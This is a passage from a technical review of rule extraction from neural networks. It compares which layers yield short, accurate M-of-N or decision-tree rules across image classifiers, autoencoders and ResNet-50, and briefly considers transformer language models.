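| Target's layer | Inputs per neuron | ReLU and tanh networks | Autoencoder network |
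|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (convolutional) | 9 | Fairly hard | Slightly easier than layer 2 |
| 2 (convolutional) | 144 | Fairly hard | Easier than in the ReLU network |
| 3 (fully connected) | At least 200 | Hardest | Easier than in the other two |
| Output | 128 | Easy | No accurate rules |

The ReLU and tanh networks had about the same lowest error at each layer, but the tanh network's rules could be made much simpler before the error rose. In the tanh network's second layer, reducing the complexity from 0.18 to 0.048 raised the error only from 6.6% to 8.4%. By comparison, the autoencoder's second layer had a slightly lower error with longer rules (6.1% at a complexity of 0.144) and a higher error with shorter ones (9.6% at 0.053).

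The paper's abstract lists the autoencoder's output layer among the easy layers. This seems to be a mistake, because both the body of the paper and Odense's fuller account, *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks* (2019), report that no rule, however complex, was accurate for that layer.

To check that output layers are generally easy, the researchers trained two more networks, one on photographs of faces and one on pictures of clothing. The table gives the rules' agreement with the output neurons, first with no penalty on complexity, then with a penalty of $\beta=0.1$. The last column gives an example rule with roughly the average complexity, calculated from their formula.

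| Dataset | Inputs per neuron | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, with penalty | Complexity, with penalty | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olivetti faces | 256 | 100% | 99.9% | 0.024 | 3-of-6 |
| MNIST digits | 128 | 99.6% | 98.7% | 0.06 | 3-of-9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1,024 | 99.3% | 98.8% | 0.06 | 30-of-60 |

The complexity figures are hard to compare between networks because the formula divides by the largest complexity possible with a given number of inputs. As the examples show, a value of 0.06 can describe a rule about 9 neurons in one network and one about 60 neurons in another. Comparisons between layers have the same problem, since layers have different numbers of inputs.

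The accuracies also need to be compared with a baseline, such as a rule that is always false. If an output neuron counts as on only when the network picks its digit, this rule is right about 90% of the time, because a digit classifier picks any given digit for about a tenth of the pictures. The MNIST rules reduce the error from about 10% to 1.3%, removing about 87% of the errors.

Some early neurons do almost as well on this measure. Odense describes a first-layer neuron in a Fashion-MNIST network for which a 3-of-6 rule was wrong on 6.1% of examples and the best single-condition rule was wrong on 33%. The search would have chosen an always-true or always-false rule if either had done better, so the neuron must be on for between 33% and 67% of the examples. The 3-of-6 rule therefore removes more than 80% of the baseline error. This is only one neuron, and the method picked it because it was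 the most informative in its feature map, but it suggests that raw accuracy exaggerates the output layer's advantage. Rarity can't fully explain that advantage, though, because the autoencoder's output neurons should be on equally rarely, and they had no accurate rules.

The car-evaluation network from the comparison with CORELS has 16 neurons in its first hidden layer and 8 in its second. The M-of-N rules for layer 2 were simpler than those for layer 1 and about 8 percentage points more accurate. The accuracy gap was nearly 6 points with CORELS, so the M-of-N form and the ordering by weight can't be the whole cause. But layer 2 has only eight neurons, so one or two could distort its average. For instance, a ReLU neuron that never switches on automatically gets a perfectly accurate rule.

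Across all these networks, Odense found no clear relation between a layer's depth and how easy its neurons were to explain. In the digit networks trained from start to finish on labels, the layer just before the output was the hardest to explain.

### Changing the source layer

The results for ERIC, which learns decision trees from kernel activations, are different because its experiments kept the target fixed. Townsend and colleagues always explained the output class of VGG-16, using conditions from one of the last six convolutional layers (8 to 13). They repeated this for ten sets of three road scenes, chosen from desert roads, driveways, forest roads, highways and streets, and for tree depths from one to five.

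The rules generally became more accurate and agreed with the network more often as the source layer moved towards the output. The exception was a spike at layer 10. The best results came from layer 13 with the deepest trees. One reason for the trend is that rules based on layer 8 have to replace everything above it, including five more convolutional layers, while rules based on layer 13 replace only the fully connected layers at the end.

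The choice of layer mattered less than the choice of scenes. Averaged over all source layers and tree depths, the rules were about 15 percentage points less accurate than the network on validation pictures. At the best layer and depth, the gap was about 10 points. But at that layer and depth, the gap on test pictures ranged from 0.1 points for desert roads, forest roads and highways to 21.3 points for driveways, forest roads and streets.

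The total length of the rules hardly changed with the source layer. Townsend and colleagues note that all six layers have 512 kernels and that layers of other sizes might behave differently. The limit on tree depth may matter more, because even the deepest trees allowed at most six conditions per rule, however complicated the layer was. A more complicated layer would then lower the accuracy instead of lengthening the rules.

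Mouton and Davel (2022), in *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs*, removed that limit. They trained fully connected networks on the MNIST digits, with ten hidden layers of 100 ReLU neurons each. For each layer, they recorded which neurons were on for each of the 55,000 training pictures and built a decision tree from these on-off patterns to the digit. The figures are averages over three networks:

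| Source layer | Distinct on-off patterns | Questions in the tree | Accuracy on test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54,739 | 4,682 | 89.6% |
| 2 | 52,265 | 1,341 | 95.7% |
| 3 | 26,357 | 184 | 97.5% |
| 4 | 5,236 | 33 | 97.8% |
| 5 | 900 | 14 | 97.9% |
| 10 | 196 | 9 | 97.8% |

In layer 1, nearly every picture has its own pattern, and the tree needs thousands of questions. In layer 10, the tree has nine questions, the fewest that can separate ten digits, and is about as accurate as the network. Most of the change happens by layer 5, halfway through the network, so a researcher who wants a compact rule about the answer doesn't always need to use the last hidden layer.

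A few unusual pictures cause much of the remaining complexity in the middle layers. When Mouton and Davel discarded patterns shared by fewer than 100 pictures, the layer 4 tree shrank from 33 questions to 9, and its test accuracy fell from 97.8% to 94.8%. Discarding the same kind of patterns for layer 3 reduced that tree's accuracy to 61%.

### Contributions at different depths

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) studied a larger network, the image classifier ResNet-50. Their method, CODEC, measures how much each feature map contributes to the output and then looks for groups of feature maps that contribute together. They ran the network on 50,000 ImageNet pictures and used integrated gradients with ten steps to score each feature map's contribution to the network's top answer.

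To measure how concentrated the contributions were, they used the Hoyer index. For contributions $c_1,\ldots,c_n$ it is

$$\frac{\sqrt{n}-\sum_i|c_i|\big/\sqrt{\sum_i c_i^2}}{\sqrt{n}-1}.$$

The index is 0 if all the contributions are the same size and 1 if only one is nonzero. Four feature maps contributing 3, 1, 0 and 0 would score 0.74. In ResNet-50, contributions were more concentrated than activations at every layer studied, and they became more concentrated with depth. A short list of feature maps can therefore explain the answer for a single picture better in a late layer than in an early one.

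Melander and colleagues averaged the contributions for each class and found that, in deeper layers, it took more independent patterns to account for 95% of the variation between classes. Different classes therefore seem to rely on different combinations of feature maps, so a single list for the whole dataset could get longer with depth even as the list for each picture gets shorter.

They also separated each feature map's positive and negative contributions. In early layers, the two tended to be similar in size, because a feature map supported the answer at some positions in the image and counted against it at others. In later layers, the two were less closely related. A rule condition such as "this feature map is on" has to count either for or against the target, so it should work better in late layers, where feature maps are less likely to do both.

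These results concern a network's answer, not a hidden target neuron. The layers closest to a target neuron in the middle of the network might show the same concentration, but the experiment doesn't test this.

### Chaining layers together

Rules can be chained across layers to try to explain an answer fully, from early features up. Townsend and colleagues tested this on desert roads, forest roads and streets, starting with rules for layer 13 alone and then adding layers 12, 11 and so on, down to 8. Accuracy fell as they added layers, although they still considered it reasonable. The total length of the rules grew exponentially, even though they had made the trees stop branching sooner to keep the length down.

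The number of rules grows exponentially because each kernel in the top rules needs its own rules, which refer to kernels in the layer below, and those kernels need rules too. Each layer has only 512 kernels, which limits the growth, but 512 sets of rules per layer would still be far too many to read.

Accuracy falls because each rule in a chain receives the answers of other rules instead of real activations. Suppose a 2-of-3 rule describes its target perfectly, but the rule for each of its three upstream neurons is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others:

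- If all three neurons are on, the target's rule gives the wrong answer only when at least two of the lower rules fail, which happens 2.8% of the time.
- If only two of them are on, it gives the wrong answer 17.2% of the time.
- If the target's rule required all three neurons instead, it would give the wrong answer 27.1% of the time when all three are on.

Errors can therefore shrink or grow as they pass to higher layers, depending on how often the inputs only just satisfy a rule. A path in ERIC's trees requires every condition to hold, so a single error can break it. If a path has five conditions, each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all five are right only 77% of the time. In real networks, the errors may be correlated. An unusual picture could make several lower rules wrong at once, and then even a higher rule that tolerates one error would fail.

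Inconsistent thresholds cause further errors. Odense and d'Avila Garcez choose an upstream neuron's threshold separately for each target, so a neuron might count as on above 0.2 in its own rule and above 0.7 in the next rule up. If its activation is 0.5, the lower rule correctly outputs "on", but the upper rule should take it as off. ERIC avoids this by giving each kernel one threshold, its average activation. For M-of-N rules, Odense suggests either averaging a neuron's thresholds or working from the top down, first setting thresholds in the last hidden layer using the network's answers, then setting those in each lower layer using the on-off states of the layer above.

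Odense decided not to build such chains, arguing that they would be no more accurate than their least accurate layer. That isn't strictly true, since the 2-of-3 rule can correct some errors from lower layers. But in the digit networks, layer 3, directly below the output, had the poorest rules, and nearly everything in the chain would have had to pass through them.

### Why some layers are easier than others

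Odense and d'Avila Garcez suggest that layer 3 is hard because its neurons have many inputs that matter little individually but a lot together. This may be part of the reason, but it can't explain why the output layer is easy. Output neurons in the digit networks have 128 inputs, almost as many as the 144 in layer 2. In Mouton and Davel's networks, every hidden layer has 100 neurons, yet the trees shrank from thousands of questions to nine.

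A tanh neuron saturates when its input is large, whether positive or negative. Its activation is then close to 1 or −1, so reducing it to on or off loses little. Odense and d'Avila Garcez propose that this is why the tanh network had simpler rules than the ReLU network. It might also be why layer 3 was hard to explain, since its neurons have no nonlinear function and so no natural division into on and off. But the autoencoder network doesn't fit this account. Its layer 3 also lacked a nonlinear function, yet was easier to explain, and its output layer had no accurate rules even though it used softmax, which pushes values towards 0 or 1.

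In VGG-16, layers 10 and 13 feed into max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block of a feature map. ERIC measures those two layers after pooling, and Townsend and colleagues suggest that this may have caused the spike at layer 10. If so, pooling probably also improved the results for layer 13, and depth explains less of the overall trend. Comparing layer 10 before and after pooling would test this. Pooling isn't necessary for the trend, which also appears in Mouton and Davel's networks, where there is none. It also doesn't guarantee simple rules, because the difficult layer 3 in the digit networks takes pooled feature maps as input.

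*Closeness to the output.* This explanation fits the experiments that vary the source layer. Training on labels tends to make a network sort its inputs by class, and the sorting is most complete in the late layers. This can also explain why the output neurons are easy targets when the layer 3 neurons just before them are hard, since the output neurons take their input from a layer that training has organised more around the classes. The autoencoder supports this account, because its first three layers learned without labels and its output layer had no accurate rules. Odense similarly attributes the easy output layer mainly to how the network learned.

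*The choice of thresholds.* Odense and d'Avila Garcez choose each target's threshold using the network's answer, so an early neuron's threshold can be nearly arbitrary, as it was for the Fashion-MNIST neuron with the 3-of-4 rule. If an arbitrary threshold falls where the neuron's activation often lies, small changes in activation would keep switching the target on and off. This could make early layers look harder to explain than they are.

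ERIC's thresholds are averages, and Mouton and Davel's are all zero, so neither depends on the answer. Both studies still found late layers to be better sources, so the advantage of late layers doesn't require thresholds that depend on the answer. But the target in both studies was the class, so they don't show whether this also holds for hidden targets. Repeating the M-of-N experiment with thresholds based on each neuron's own range of activations would test this directly.

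### How far this applies to language models

In VGG-16, information from layer 8 can reach layer 13 only through the layers between them. In a transformer, the residual stream can carry the output of a neuron in layer 3 directly to a neuron in layer 20. The nearest layer therefore isn't necessarily the best source, although Knittel and Pfister found that the layers just before a target supply more than their share of its relevant inputs. In most layers of their small language models, the top 5% of upstream units were enough to identify when a target was active. This is some evidence that early targets in language models aren't especially hard to explain.

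The output layer also differs greatly in size, since a digit classifier chooses between ten answers while a language model scores tens of thousands of possible tokens or more. Language models are trained end to end to predict the next token, as the ReLU and tanh networks were to recognise digits, so short rules for some output tokens seem possible. However, small image networks are too different from language models for their results to show that such rules exist.

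In language models, the layer also affects how well nearby words explain a neuron's activation. In the *ADAG* experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers, and explained less and less of it in later ones.

The effects of neurons on the output followed the opposite pattern. In 100 web documents, *ADAG* found the neuron in each layer that contributed most to the score for the actual next token. In the first layer, the top neuron was at an earlier token than the one the model was predicting from more than half the time. In later layers, it was more often at the token the model was predicting from. Early neurons therefore tend to respond to nearby words and affect predictions further on, while late neurons tend to draw on distant words and affect the prediction at their own position.

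Someone who describes a late neuron by reading only the last few words before it activates will therefore often miss the cause. But late neurons don't necessarily need long explanations. *ADAG* traced activations to words, not to upstream neurons, and a late neuron might depend on a few neurons at its own position that already carry the information from distant words.

CODEC provides only partial evidence that findings from image networks apply to transformers. Melander and colleagues also tried it on a vision transformer, an image classifier built much like a language model. Contributions were again more concentrated than activations, but removing the feature maps that CODEC selected was less effective than in ResNet-50. The researchers tested language models only to see whether the method could handle networks of that size.

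### Choosing a layer in practice

If the target is already fixed, the nearest layers are sensible to start with. In an image network, feature maps both before and after pooling are worth trying. In a language model, every earlier layer is a candidate, but comparing the nearest few layers with the full set shows whether the explanation needs distant ones. Outside the first few layers, the candidates should include neurons at other tokens.

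If the target is the network's output, a researcher can try several source layers and use the earliest one that still gives short, accurate rules. Rules based on an earlier layer explain more of the network's computation. In Mouton and Davel's networks, the earliest suitable layer would have been layer 4 or 5 of 10.

Comparisons between layers should report the number of neurons in each rule, not only its normalised complexity, and should compare the rule's accuracy with that of a rule that is always true or always false. Reporting the spread within each layer also helps, because two neurons in the same layer can differ a lot.

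For most purposes, one good set of rules is more useful than a long chain. A chain needs one threshold per neuron, and its accuracy should be measured by running the whole chain, with each rule using the outputs of the rules below it. When that accuracy drops sharply, another kind of explanation can replace the lower rules. Odense did this for one person in the face-recognition network. A 3-of-5 rule about the last hidden layer agreed with the network on every picture, and Odense then used visualisation methods to find the parts of the photograph behind each condition. One neuron responded mainly to the shoulders, part of the chin and the area above the right eye. The images were too indistinct to give the neurons clear names, but using them avoided the inaccurate rules that a chain would have needed for layer 3.
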